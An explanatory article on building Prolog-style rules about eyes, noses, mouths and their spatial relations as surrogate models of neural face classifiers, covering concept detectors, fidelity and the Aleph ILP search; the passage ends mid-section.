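# Symbolic rules about concepts and their spatial relations as surrogate models of neural image classifiers

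## What are symbolic surrogate models, and why describe a face by its parts and their positions?

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to a class, such as "cat" or "dog". Many of the most successful ones are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and people can't work out why a network classified a particular photograph as a cat by reading those numbers. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain these decisions. One of its tools is the surrogate model, a simpler model that researchers train to give the same answers as the network and then read instead of the network. A surrogate is symbolic when it consists of logical statements about things people can name, such as "the nose is above the mouth".

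Faces make a convenient test because a normal face and a scrambled one can contain the same kinds of parts and differ only in their arrangement. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, trained networks on artificial face images, which they named the Picasso dataset. Every image contains two eyes, one nose and one mouth. In half of the images the parts are in their usual places. In the other half they are swapped, so that an eye may be in the middle of the face and the mouth where an eye belongs. Standard networks learn to distinguish the two almost perfectly, but their answers alone do not show whether they rely on the order from eyes down to mouth or on something else that correlates with it.

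### Inside a convolutional network

The image classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN takes a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. It processes them in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as input.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights, say three cells by three, that slide across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the input values underneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the input resembles the pattern in the weights. The sums form a new grid, called the filter's activation map, so a layer with 256 filters produces 256 maps. Between convolutional layers there are usually pooling layers, which shrink each map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. After a few pooling layers, a single cell of an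 activation map corresponds to a sizeable patch of the original image.

According to *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (Rabold, 2024), filters in the early layers of these networks respond to edges and blobs of colour, those in later layers to shapes and textures, and those in the last layers to whole objects. In the classic design, the network then flattens the final maps into one list of numbers and passes it to fully connected layers, which weigh all the numbers together to produce a score. For the Picasso task, the score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is the boundary between "scrambled" and "normal".

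An activation map records where features appear in the image, so later layers receive information about both what is in the image and where it is. A relation such as "above" could therefore affect the network's decision. A concept, meaning a part or property that people can name, such as a nose, need not correspond to a single filter. It may be spread over many filters, and finding it takes a separately trained detector.

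### What heatmaps leave out

Researchers usually explain an image classifier's decision with a heatmap, which marks the image regions that contributed to it. Two popular methods for producing heatmaps are LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME cuts the image into patches, blanks out random selections of them, and fits a weight to each patch based on how the class score changes. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of one layer, weights each map by how sensitive the class score is to it, and adds them up.

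Heatmaps work well when the reason for a decision is that something is present in the image. Rabold recalls a well-known demonstration by the makers of LIME, who trained a classifier on wolves photographed only in snow and huskies photographed without it. The classifier learned to detect snow. A heatmap that highlights the ground instead of the animal is enough to explain its decisions.

A heatmap is not enough for the Picasso faces because it doesn't show whether the network uses the arrangement of the parts. The heatmap of a normal face may highlight the eyes, nose and mouth, and the heatmap of a scrambled face may highlight the same parts in other places. Someone comparing the two will guess that the arrangement matters, but only because they know what faces look like. The heatmaps would look the same if the network merely needed a nose and a mouth somewhere in the image. *Enriching Visual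 with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with coloured blocks: if a heatmap highlights a green block and a blue block, the reason may be that both are present or that the green one is on top of the blue one. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism, saying that methods of this kind answer only the question "where".

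Relations are one of five kinds of information that, according to Rabold and colleagues, highlighting cannot convey:

- Feature values. Colour over an eye does not show whether tightened lids (a sign of pain) or wide-open ones (a sign of startle) made the difference.
- Quantification. An inspector may accept a wheel rim because all of its blowholes, the small cavities left by casting, are under half a millimetre across. Marking the blowholes conveys neither the "all" nor the limit.
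- Negation. A person with a flower in hand is no terrorist because there is no weapon in that hand. Highlighting the flower does not express the absence.
- Relations. In a tower the windows lie above each other, in a bungalow side by side, and highlighted windows look equally important in both.
- Recursion. In a circle of stones the defining pattern may be that each stone is larger than the one before, however many stones there are. No set of highlighted stones expresses "and so on".

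The list is somewhat too harsh on negation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a survey of surveys, describes a method called CEM that extends heatmapping to features that must be absent for the classifier's answer to stay the same. Relations are the harder case, and they matter outside toy images. Rabold points out that a fracture in the middle of the thigh bone usually means a cast and some months of rest, while one at the neck of the same bone can mean a prosthesis. Highlighting "fracture" and "bone" leaves out where on the bone the fracture is, which the doctor needs to know.

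### Surrogates, fidelity and scope

The aim of surrogate training fits in one line. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the original model, the "teacher", as *h* and look for a surrogate *g* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here *L* measures how far *g* departs from the teacher, *R* measures how complicated *g* is, and *λ* sets how heavily complexity is penalized. A longer rule can usually follow the network more closely, which lowers *L* but raises *R*, and a rule that is too long becomes unreadable.

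Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original model give the same answer. For a set *E* of images, with *f(e)* as the network's answer on image *e* and *g(e)* as the surrogate's, Rabold computes it as

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} I\big(f(e)=g(e)\big)$$

where *I* is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The true class of the image appears nowhere in the formula. If the network mistakes a scrambled face for a normal one, a rule that makes the same mistake gains fidelity, and a rule that classifies the face correctly loses it. That is as it should be, since the rule is there to describe the network. It also means that fidelity is a statement about answers on the images in *E*, and it leaves open how the network arrived at them.

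The choice of *E* depends on what needs explaining. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the network called a particular image a face. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning (2020)* defines a local surrogate as one that approximates the model in some neighbourhood of a single input, for example on slightly altered copies of it. Outside that neighbourhood, the surrogate may be quite wrong. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, so its surrogate has to hold up across all the data. Heatmaps are local, while the face rules of Rabold and colleagues are global, with one rule per network. *Context-Adaptive Inference (2026)* notes that a global rule may smooth over regions where the model behaves differently than it does elsewhere. For example, a network that used one cue for bearded faces and another for clean-shaven ones could still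 be given a single rule.

Surrogate explanations are post hoc, meaning that they are made after the network has been trained and don't change it. The alternative is a model that people can read by design, such as a short decision tree. Vidal and Ferry follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in preferring readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible, though they accept that more complex models often predict better. Rabold gives the practical reason for using surrogates in vision. Programs that learn logical rules need symbols as input, but images consist of pixels, so the network still classifies the images and the rule explains its decisions.

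That argument is now weaker, because making a classifier readable by design does not always reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues built a classifier that finds concepts in image patches and reasons over a graph of them to make its prediction. Across four datasets, its AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes, was on average 3.7% higher in relative terms than that of a standard network. However, this approach does not help with a network that is already trained and in use.

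### Two kinds of rule

The less expressive kind of rule-based surrogate is propositional, meaning that its if-then rules are built from facts that are true or false of the whole image. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models (2026)*, a recent example, treats each concept as a yes-or-no property of an image, and experts combine present and absent concepts into rules for each class. For faces, such a rule might be "if the image contains an eye, a nose and a mouth, it is a face."

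This rule is useless on the Picasso images because every image in the dataset contains an eye, a nose and a mouth. Any combination of these three facts with "and", "or" and "not" gives the same answer for all images, so on a balanced test set it will agree with an accurate network about half of the time.

A first-order rule has variables that stand for individual parts, and it can express relations between them, such as "there is a part A that is a nose and a part B that is a mouth, and A is above B." A propositional rule can also express this by treating "the nose is above the mouth" as a single yes-or-no fact about the image, but it needs a separate fact for each ordered pair of parts and each relation. With two relations ("above" and "left of"), there are 24 possible facts for four parts and 180 for ten. A first-order rule needs only the two relations and can apply them to any parts, including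 parts it does not name.

Whether spatial relations improve a description depends on the images. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence (2025)* compares rules that only list parts, such as a bird's head, wing and beak, with rules that also relate them, such as the head being adjacent to the wing and to the left of the beak. The relational rules covered more images than the part lists on CUB200 (photographs of birds) and a Stanford dataset, but not on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. One difficulty may be that these relations change with the direction the object faces, since a bird's head lies to the left of its beak only when the bird faces right. Upright faces seen from the front, as in the Picasso dataset, suit spatial rules about as well as any images do.

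### How to read a rule

Researchers in this area write their rules in the notation of Prolog, a programming language for logic. Rabold and colleagues obtained the following rule for VGG16, a widely used convolutional network. The lines about the mouth and the nose have traded places here, which doesn't change the rule's meaning:

```
face(F) :-
    contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth),
    contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
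    top_of(A, B),
    contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).
```

In Prolog, `:-` means "if". The head of the rule, on the left, is the conclusion. The body, on the right, is the list of conditions, and each comma between conditions means "and". Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, so F can be any image and A, B and C any parts. Names in lower case are either constants, such as `nose`, or predicates, such as `top_of`, which express properties and relations. `top_of(A, B)` means that A is above B, so the order inside the brackets matters. The whole rule means that F is a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, the nose is above the mouth, and some further part is above the nose.

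Eyes don't appear in the rule, but the unnamed part C must be an eye, because the only parts in the Picasso images are eyes, a nose and a mouth. The rule requires C to lie above the nose, which excludes the nose itself and the mouth below it.

The rule mentions only one eye, but it is enough to pick out a normal face because the parts in these images only ever occupy the four usual places: two at the top, one in the centre and one at the bottom. If the two eyes are interchangeable, there are twelve ways to fill those places. The rule requires something above the nose and the mouth below it, so the nose must be in the centre and the mouth at the bottom, which leaves the top two places for the eyes. Only the normal face satisfies the rule. If the nose and mouth are swapped, `top_of(A, B)` fails and the rule no longer classifies the image as a face. Other rules would pick out the same arrangement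 equally well, which will matter when judging what high fidelity proves.

To derive a rule like this from a trained network, Rabold and colleagues first use small detectors to locate eyes, noses and mouths from the network's activation maps. From these positions they compute which parts lie above or to the left of which others, and record the results as logical facts. They then sort a sample of images into "face" and "not a face" according to the network's outputs rather than the true labels. They give the facts and the two groups to Aleph, a program that searches for a short rule covering the first group while avoiding the second. Finally, they count how often the rule and the network agree on test images.

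## How are eyes, noses and mouths found inside a network?

Learning a rule about noses and mouths requires locating them in every image, but a network that separates normal faces from scrambled ones has no output for their locations. Each layer does produce activation maps, one per filter. The values of all the maps in a layer at one position form a list of numbers called the activation vector of that position. A concept detector is a small extra classifier that takes this vector as input and outputs whether a concept, such as a nose, is at that position.

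Researchers usually make the detector linear. It has one weight per filter and one threshold, and the concept counts as present where

$$\langle v_c, v \rangle > t_c$$

Here *v* is the activation vector, *v_c* is the concept vector of weights, and *t_c* is the threshold. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. In a layer with only three filters, activations of (0.2, 3.0, 1.1) and a nose vector of (−1, 2, 0.5) give −0.2 + 6.0 + 0.55 = 6.35. If the threshold is 4, this sum counts as a detected nose.

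The detector is kept this simple because a large enough one could learn to recognise noses from almost any input, even raw pixels, and its success would then reveal little about the network. A linear detector can only take a weighted sum of what the filters have already computed.

### From single filters to combinations

The simplest concept vector has a 1 for a single filter and zeros for all the others. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for single filters that detect a concept. It uses Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and their parts. Many of the labels mark the exact pixels. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) describes the procedure. For each filter, Network Dissection sets a cut-off that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed. It enlarges the filter's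 activation map to the size of the image, marks the places above the cut-off, and measures their overlap with the area labelled as a concept, such as a dog or a wheel. The filter with the best overlap becomes the detector for that concept.

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method called TCAV, which instead uses a layer's activations for the whole image. Given some images with stripes and some without, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. TCAV then measures how much a class score, such as the one for "zebra", changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. This doesn't help with scrambled faces, because every Picasso image contains a nose and what matters is where it is.

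Net2Vec, from the same year, supplies the position by applying one concept vector at every cell of the activation maps. It keeps a cut-off *T_k* for each filter *k* and adds a learned weight *w_k*:

$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot I\big(A_k(x) > T_k\big)\Big)$$

*A_k(x)* is the filter's activation map for image *x*, and *I* is 1 where the activation exceeds the cut-off and 0 elsewhere. The function *σ* maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 means the concept is there. This happens exactly where the active filters' weights add up to more than zero. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights from Broden's pixel labels.

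Each concept is represented by a list of weights, or vector, so the angle between two vectors measures how similarly the network represents the concepts. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier, the vector closest to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. Fong and Vedaldi also tried adding and subtracting concept vectors, as people do with word vectors in language processing. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", though with a cosine of only 0.17.

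### Training the detectors on faces

Rabold and colleagues based their face-part detectors on Net2Vec but, as Schwalbe and Schels had suggested in 2020, gave each detector a window of neighbouring cells instead of a single cell. One cell may cover little more than a nostril, so a detector given only that cell may learn to find nostrils instead of noses.

The training labels come from FASSEG, the collection of face photographs used to make the Picasso images, which includes masks marking the pixels of every eye, nose and mouth. For each of the three concepts, Rabold and colleagues used 452 images with masks for training and validation and 48 for testing. Experts in other fields rarely have such masks, and Rabold later used only a few hand labels.

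A mask has the resolution of the image, while an activation map is much coarser. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a map has 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, and there may be no window on this grid that lines up well with a particular nose. Rabold and colleagues therefore converted the masks into a target that allows for imperfect alignment, which they call intersection encoding. The target for a cell is "yes" if the window centred on it overlaps the part by more than a set threshold. They chose 0.5 for noses, 0.8 for mouths and 0.7 for eyes. If the threshold is too high, there may be no window that passes it, and the part disappears from the training data. The method also requires a part to have roughly the same size in every image, which is true of these faces but would not be true of a crowd at varying distances.

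Small parts cause another problem. Suppose that a nose covers 3 of 100 cells. A detector that never reports a nose is right about 97 of them, so counting correct cells would reward it for doing nothing. The Dice loss avoids this by measuring overlap. With *p_i* as the detector's output for cell *i*, between 0 and 1, and *m_i* as the target, 0 or 1, a common form of it is

$$1 - \frac{2\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_i p_i + \sum_i m_i}$$

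The Dice loss is 0 for a perfect match and close to 1 for a detector that outputs "no" for every cell. Rabold and colleagues combined it, at five times the weight, with balanced cross-entropy, which penalises each wrong or uncertain cell and gives the scarce "yes" cells extra weight. They also applied *σ* before enlarging the output to image size, because Net2Vec's reverse order gives too much influence to pixels along the edge of a part.

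Training the same detector twice gives two different concept vectors. Rabold and colleagues list possible reasons: a few unusual examples can shift the boundary, many boundaries may fit in the gap between "nose" and "not nose", and the optimisation is partly random. They therefore trained fifteen detectors per concept and layer, in three rounds of five-fold cross-validation (each round splits the data into five parts and trains five detectors, each with a different part left out), and averaged them.

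The average needs some care. Multiplying a concept vector and its threshold by ten leaves every answer unchanged, but it makes the vector count ten times as much in a plain average. The mean of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points almost the same way as (10, 0). Rabold and colleagues therefore first divided each detector by the length of its vector, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1) in this example, whose mean lies halfway between them. For *N* detectors, the averaged one reports the concept where

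$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\langle v_i, v\rangle - t_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert} > 0$$

Each term in the sum is the signed distance from the activation vector to one detector's boundary, and the sum is also a linear detector. In tests, it performed as well as the average single run or slightly better. The main benefit is that the result depends less on chance.

### How well do the detectors work?

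Rabold and colleagues scored the detectors by set intersection over union, a measure they took from Net2Vec. If *M(x)* is the area that the detector marks in image *x*, and *L(x)* the area it should mark, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L(x)|}$$

with both sums running over all test images that contain the concept. Say the target is a square of 4 by 4 cells, and the detector marks a square of the same size two cells too far to the right. The two squares share 8 cells and together cover 24. In another image the detector's square is two cells too far right and one too low, which leaves 6 shared cells out of 26. The score for both images is (8 + 6) / (24 + 26) = 0.28.

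The face detectors reached about that level. The table gives the best score for each part and the layer where Rabold and colleagues found it. For ResNeXt-50, a newer and deeper network than the other two, they counted blocks of several layers instead of single layers.

| Network | Nose | Mouth | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.23 (layer 2) | 0.24 (layer 2) | 0.27 (layer 2) |
| VGG16 | 0.33 (layer 7) | 0.30 (layer 6) | 0.35 (layer 6) |
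| ResNeXt-50 | 0.26 (block 6) | 0.24 (block 5) | 0.30 (block 7) |

None of the best results comes from the final layers, even though filters there respond to larger and more complete things. Face parts are small, and earlier layers have finer maps. Rabold and colleagues left out the earliest layers because each cell there covers too little of the image to contain a whole part. They suspected that coarse maps still lowered the scores.

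These scores are low for a precise outline, but they may be good enough for learning a rule, because the next step reduces each marked area to its centre. A detector that marks an 8 by 8 square centred on a 4 by 4 target scores only 0.25, but its centre is exactly right. The shifted squares above score about the same, but there the centre is off by half the width of a nose. So the score alone doesn't show whether a part's position is wrong. On Picasso faces, even errors in position should rarely matter, since the four places for parts are far apart and a nose that is off by half its width is still above the mouth.

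Adding up areas over all images can also hide images in which a filter misses the concept completely. Fong and Vedaldi computed the overlap separately for each image and found that the best single filter for "dog" scored zero on many pictures of dogs, often because its activation did not exceed the cut-off anywhere in the picture.

### One filter or many?

Those misses are one reason why Fong and Vedaldi argued against looking for a concept in a single filter. They compared the best single filter in AlexNet with a learned combination of all filters in the same layer. The combination marked the concept at least as well as the single filter for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the last. Where the single filter did better, the concept usually had few training examples or took up less than 1% of the image, so the problem may be in how the combination's weights were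 trained. In networks trained on labelled images, combining filters improved the results by a factor of two to four.

A combination does not need many filters. Fong and Vedaldi limited how many of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer a combination could use. The overlap peaked at 8 filters for object parts, which include eyes and noses, at 16 for whole objects, and at 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) adopts the limit of 16 for one of its comparison methods.

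A single filter could also be the best detector for several concepts. For example, filter 66 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detects the torso of a grazing animal.

Recent work on language models seems to contradict this picture. Their neurons, single units within a layer, are the closest counterpart to filters. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*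 (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, likewise presents neurons as units that can be described briefly.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a neuron can respond to only one thing and still not be enough to detect a concept. One filter might respond only to nostrils and another only to the bridge of the nose, and a good nose detector would need both. Shone and Dunlap found something similar with facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons were related to that fact. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neurons they selected as detectors of harmful text usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which resembles Net2Vec's result for images. Larger models still need many neurons. *LLMs are not already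 clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep active for each piece of text to predict almost as well as before, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Filter 66 could even support Cammarata's side. The filter appears to detect three concepts because Broden labels sheep, horses and cows separately, but "torso of a grazing animal" is a single concept. Whether a filter counts as mixed depends partly on the vocabulary people use to describe it.

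It is unclear how much of this applies to the networks in the face experiments. The 90% estimate and the results of Shone and Dunlap come from language models, but Cammarata also reports on an image classifier, InceptionV1 from 2014. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to its architecture. Rabold and colleagues used standard AlexNet and VGG16 networks, which date from the same years as the original InceptionV1, so the result for the original is probably the better guide to them.

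If the only goal is to find noses, a detector that uses all the filters is the safer choice, since it can still give nearly all its weight to one of them. But its weights don't reliably show which filters encode the concept. VGG16 had the highest scores of the three networks and also the least stable concept vectors. The mean cosine distance between its averaged eye vector and the vectors from single runs was 0.20, an angle of about 37 degrees, compared with 0.02 in ResNeXt-50. Quite different sets of weights evidently detected eyes about equally well.

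### Are these the right concepts, and does the network use them?

People chose the concepts "eye", "nose" and "mouth" because they know what matters in a face. The network may depend on something else. For example, it could separate normal from scrambled faces by how well the skin around each part matches its surroundings. The detectors would still find every nose, but no rule built from these concepts could include the information the network used to decide.

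Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure for this called completeness, which is how much of the information relevant to the network's output a chosen set of concept vectors covers. If the final decision has to rely on the concept scores alone and accuracy stays near its original level, the concepts are complete for the task. If accuracy drops to the level of guessing, they miss the information the task requires. Completeness also depends on the form of the scores. On Picasso images, yes-or-no answers to "is there a nose?" cover none of this information, whereas a map of where the noses are could cover much of it.

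Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider completeness and that their concepts may not match the features that determine the network's decision. They suggest starting from a much larger list of concepts, since the program that learns the rules is good at discarding irrelevant facts. Alternatively, they suggest taking concepts from the network itself, though people may not be able to name them. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) followed the second suggestion, selecting concepts by their relevance to the network's decisions.

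Even a perfect detector shows only that a layer contains information about a part. Rabold and colleagues took networks already trained on the photographs of ImageNet and retrained only the fully connected layers and the last two convolutional layers (in ResNeXt-50, the last two blocks) on Picasso faces. All the layers in the table come before the retrained ones, so they kept their ImageNet weights. The same detectors would therefore mark the same eyes, noses and mouths if they were attached to the original ImageNet classifiers, which had no training on scrambled faces. The retrained layers receive this information as part of their input, but the detector scores do not measure whether they use it.

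## How do the positions of parts become a logical rule?

A concept detector turns an image into a mask, a grid of ones and zeros in which the ones mark where it found, say, a nose. Programs that learn logical rules need statements about named things instead of masks, such as "part 3 is a nose" and "part 3 is above part 4". To get such statements, Rabold and colleagues reduce the masks to points, compare the points in pairs, and record the results as facts.

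### From masks to points

After enlarging a mask to the size of the image, Rabold and colleagues look for connected patches of ones. There are often stray patches where the detector made a mistake, so they keep only the largest patch for the nose and the largest for the mouth. For the eyes they keep the two largest. The position of a patch is the centre of its bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it:

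$$x = \frac{x_{\min}+x_{\max}}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{y_{\min}+y_{\max}}{2}$$

The midpoint between a patch's edges is easy to compute but sensitive to the patch's outline. Suppose a nose patch runs from *x* = 96 to *x* = 128, so that its centre is at 112. If a thin streak of wrongly marked pixels extends the patch to *x* = 160, the centre moves to 128, although the area has hardly changed. The average position of all the pixels in the patch would move much less.

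The procedure also relies on every image having exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes. If the detector misses an eye, the second-largest patch may be a smudge on the cheek, which the procedure then labels as an eye. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge the fixed numbers as a limitation and suggest setting a maximum number of occurrences instead.

### When is one part above another?

Rabold and colleagues use four relations: `top_of`, `bottom_of`, `left_of` and `right_of`. Pixel rows are usually numbered from the top of the image, so a smaller *y* means a higher position. Part A is above part B if it is higher and the horizontal offset between them is at most twice the vertical one:

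$$\text{top\_of}(A,B):\quad y_A < y_B \ \text{ and } \ |x_A-x_B| \le 2\,|y_A-y_B|$$

The definition of "left of" swaps the two directions:

$$\text{left\_of}(A,B):\quad x_A < x_B \ \text{ and } \ |y_A-y_B| \le 2\,|x_A-x_B|$$

The second condition keeps "above" from applying to parts that are nearly side by side. In a slightly tilted face, one eye may be 3 pixels higher than the other and 64 pixels away from it. Since 64 is more than twice 3, neither eye counts as above the other.

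A counts as above B if it lies within about 63 degrees of straight up from B, and as left of B if it lies within about 63 degrees of directly left. The two ranges overlap in a diagonal zone about 37 degrees wide, where A is both above and to the left of B. This overlap makes the facts more stable, because a part near the diagonal keeps both relations despite a small error in position. If there were a sharp border at 45 degrees, the same error could turn "above" into "left of".

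### A face as a list of facts

These positions are invented but plausible for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The eyes are at (80, 90) and (144, 90), the nose is at (112, 130), and the mouth is at (112, 170). "Left" and "right" refer to the image, not to the person in it.

| Pair | Horizontal offset | Vertical offset | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye, right eye | 64 | 0 | left eye is left of right eye |
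| Left eye, nose | 32 | 40 | left eye is above nose and left of it |
| Right eye, nose | 32 | 40 | right eye is above nose; nose is left of right eye |
| Left eye, mouth | 32 | 80 | left eye is above mouth |
| Right eye, mouth | 32 | 80 | right eye is above mouth |
| Nose, mouth | 0 | 40 | nose is above mouth |

The left eye is in the diagonal zone of the nose. It is above the nose because the horizontal offset, 32, is at most twice the vertical offset, 40, and it is left of the nose because 40 is at most twice 32. It is not left of the mouth because the vertical offset between them, 80, is more than twice the horizontal offset, 32.

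In Prolog notation, the whole face comes to sixteen facts. Here `f1` is the image, and `p1` to `p4` are the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth:

```
contains(f1, p1).   isa(p1, eye).
contains(f1, p2).   isa(p2, eye).
contains(f1, p3).   isa(p3, nose).
contains(f1, p4).   isa(p4, mouth).

top_of(p1, p3).     top_of(p2, p3).     top_of(p3, p4).
top_of(p1, p4).     top_of(p2, p4).
left_of(p1, p2).    left_of(p1, p3).    left_of(p3, p2).
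```

Every part gets a name that occurs in no other image, so the nose of one face can't be listed as above the mouth of another. The facts for all images together form the background knowledge, which does not include the parts' coordinates, their sizes or the distances between them.

ILP programs usually make the closed-world assumption, which means that any statement that does not follow from the background knowledge counts as false. The list leaves out `top_of(p4, p3)`, which would place the mouth above the nose, so it needs no separate fact stating that the mouth is not above the nose.

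Rabold and colleagues also leave out `right_of` and `bottom_of`, because they are the inverses of the other two relations. The right eye is right of the nose exactly when the nose is left of the right eye, so any rule with `right_of` can use `left_of` instead, with the two parts swapped. Both relations have to be left out of the rule language as well as the facts. If a rule could still contain `right_of` when there were no facts about it, the closed-world assumption would make the relation false for every pair of parts.

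### What does the learning program have to find?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. Its input is the background knowledge *B*, a set of positive examples *E⁺* and a set of negative examples *E⁻*. For the face networks, an example is a statement such as `face(f1)`, which is positive if the network classified image `f1` as a normal face and negative if it did not.

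Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the task as finding a set of rules *H*, called the hypothesis, such that

$$H \cup B \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad H \cup B \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

The symbol ⊨ stands for "entails", which means that if everything on the left is true, the statement on the right must be true too. So the rules and the facts together must entail that every positive example is a face, and must not entail this for any negative example. Rabold lists two more conditions, one of which is that the background knowledge alone must not entail the positive examples, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn.

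For example, suppose *H* contains only the rule that an image is a face if its nose is above its mouth. For `f1`, the rule and the facts entail `face(f1)`, because `p3` is a nose, `p4` is a mouth and `top_of(p3, p4)` is on the list. In ILP terms, the rule covers `f1`. But it also covers a scrambled image with the nose where the left eye should be and the mouth at the bottom. If the network rejects that image, the rule covers a negative example, and *H* fails the second condition.

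With real data, there may be no set of rules that meets both conditions. According to Cropper and Dumančić, most ILP programs therefore look for rules that cover as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

### How Aleph searches for a rule

Rabold and colleagues used Aleph, an ILP program by Ashwin Srinivasan that grew out of a project he began with Rui Camacho at Oxford in 1993. Srinivasan documents the program in *The Aleph Manual* (2004), and the page for *aleph*, a version for SWI-Prolog, reproduces the manual's text.

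Before Aleph can search, someone has to tell it what rules may look like. This is mostly done with mode declarations. Declarations that would permit the face rules look like this:

```
:- modeh(*, face(+image)).
:- modeb(*, contains(+image, -part)).
:- modeb(*, isa(+part, #type)).
:- modeb(*, top_of(+part, +part)).
:- modeb(*, left_of(+part, +part)).
```

`modeh` describes the head of a rule and `modeb` the conditions in its body. A plus sign marks a variable that must occur earlier in the rule, a minus sign marks one that the condition may introduce, and `#` marks a constant such as `nose`. The star means that a condition can have any number of answers. Under these declarations, a rule has to introduce a part with `contains` before it can name the part's type or relate it to another part.

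Aleph then repeats four steps:

1. It selects a positive example that no rule covers yet. If there is none left, it stops.
2. It builds the most specific rule that covers this example and obeys the declarations. The manual calls this rule the bottom clause.
3. It searches for the best rule that uses only some of the bottom clause's conditions. With fewer conditions, a rule is more general, meaning that it covers at least the same images and possibly more.
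4. It adds the best rule to the hypothesis, removes all positive examples that the rule covers, and returns to the first step.

For the face above, the bottom clause contains all sixteen facts, with variables instead of the names of the image and its parts:

```
face(F) :-
    contains(F, A), isa(A, eye),
    contains(F, B), isa(B, eye),
    contains(F, C), isa(C, nose),
    contains(F, D), isa(D, mouth),
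    top_of(A, C), top_of(B, C), top_of(C, D),
    top_of(A, D), top_of(B, D),
    left_of(A, B), left_of(A, C), left_of(C, B).
```

This rule is correct for `f1` but too specific. If a narrower normal face had its left eye only 18 pixels to the left of the nose, with the same vertical offset of 40, `left_of(A, C)` would be false and the rule would not cover that face.

In the third step, Aleph starts from the other end. It begins with the head alone, which covers every image, and adds conditions from the bottom clause one at a time. By default, it tries shorter rules before longer ones and gives each rule the score

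$$P - N$$

where *P* is the number of positive examples the rule covers and *N* the number of negative ones. Adding a condition can only reduce the number of covered images, so a rule that covers 30 positive examples can never lead to a score above 30. If Aleph already has a rule with a score of 45, it can ignore all extensions of the first one.

The declarations also make the search much smaller. There are 26,333 ways to choose at most seven of the sixteen conditions, but only 790 of them introduce every part with `contains` before using it. Aleph examines up to 5,000 candidates per search by default, so it could check all 790.

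The four steps can produce several rules, and an image counts as a face if at least one rule covers it. The result may depend on the order of the examples, because Aleph normally picks the next example in the file that no rule covers yet. According to the SWI-Prolog documentation, a slower command called `induce_max` avoids this by searching from every example.

### Twelve arrangements of a face

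The following calculation uses the invented positions above, not published results, to illustrate how the search arrives at a rule. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in twelve ways. Suppose Aleph gets one image of each arrangement, and a network accepts the normal face and rejects the other eleven.

| Conditions | Arrangements covered | Score *P* − *N* |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 1 − 11 = −10 |
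| there is a nose and a mouth | 12 | 1 − 11 = −10 |
| something is above the nose | 6 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| the nose is above the mouth | 5 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| the nose is above the mouth, and something is above the nose | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The nose is above the mouth in five arrangements. In four of them, the nose is in one of the two top places and the mouth is in the centre or at the bottom. In the fifth, the nose is in the centre and the mouth is at the bottom. Nothing is above the top places, so the condition that something is above the nose leaves only the normal face.

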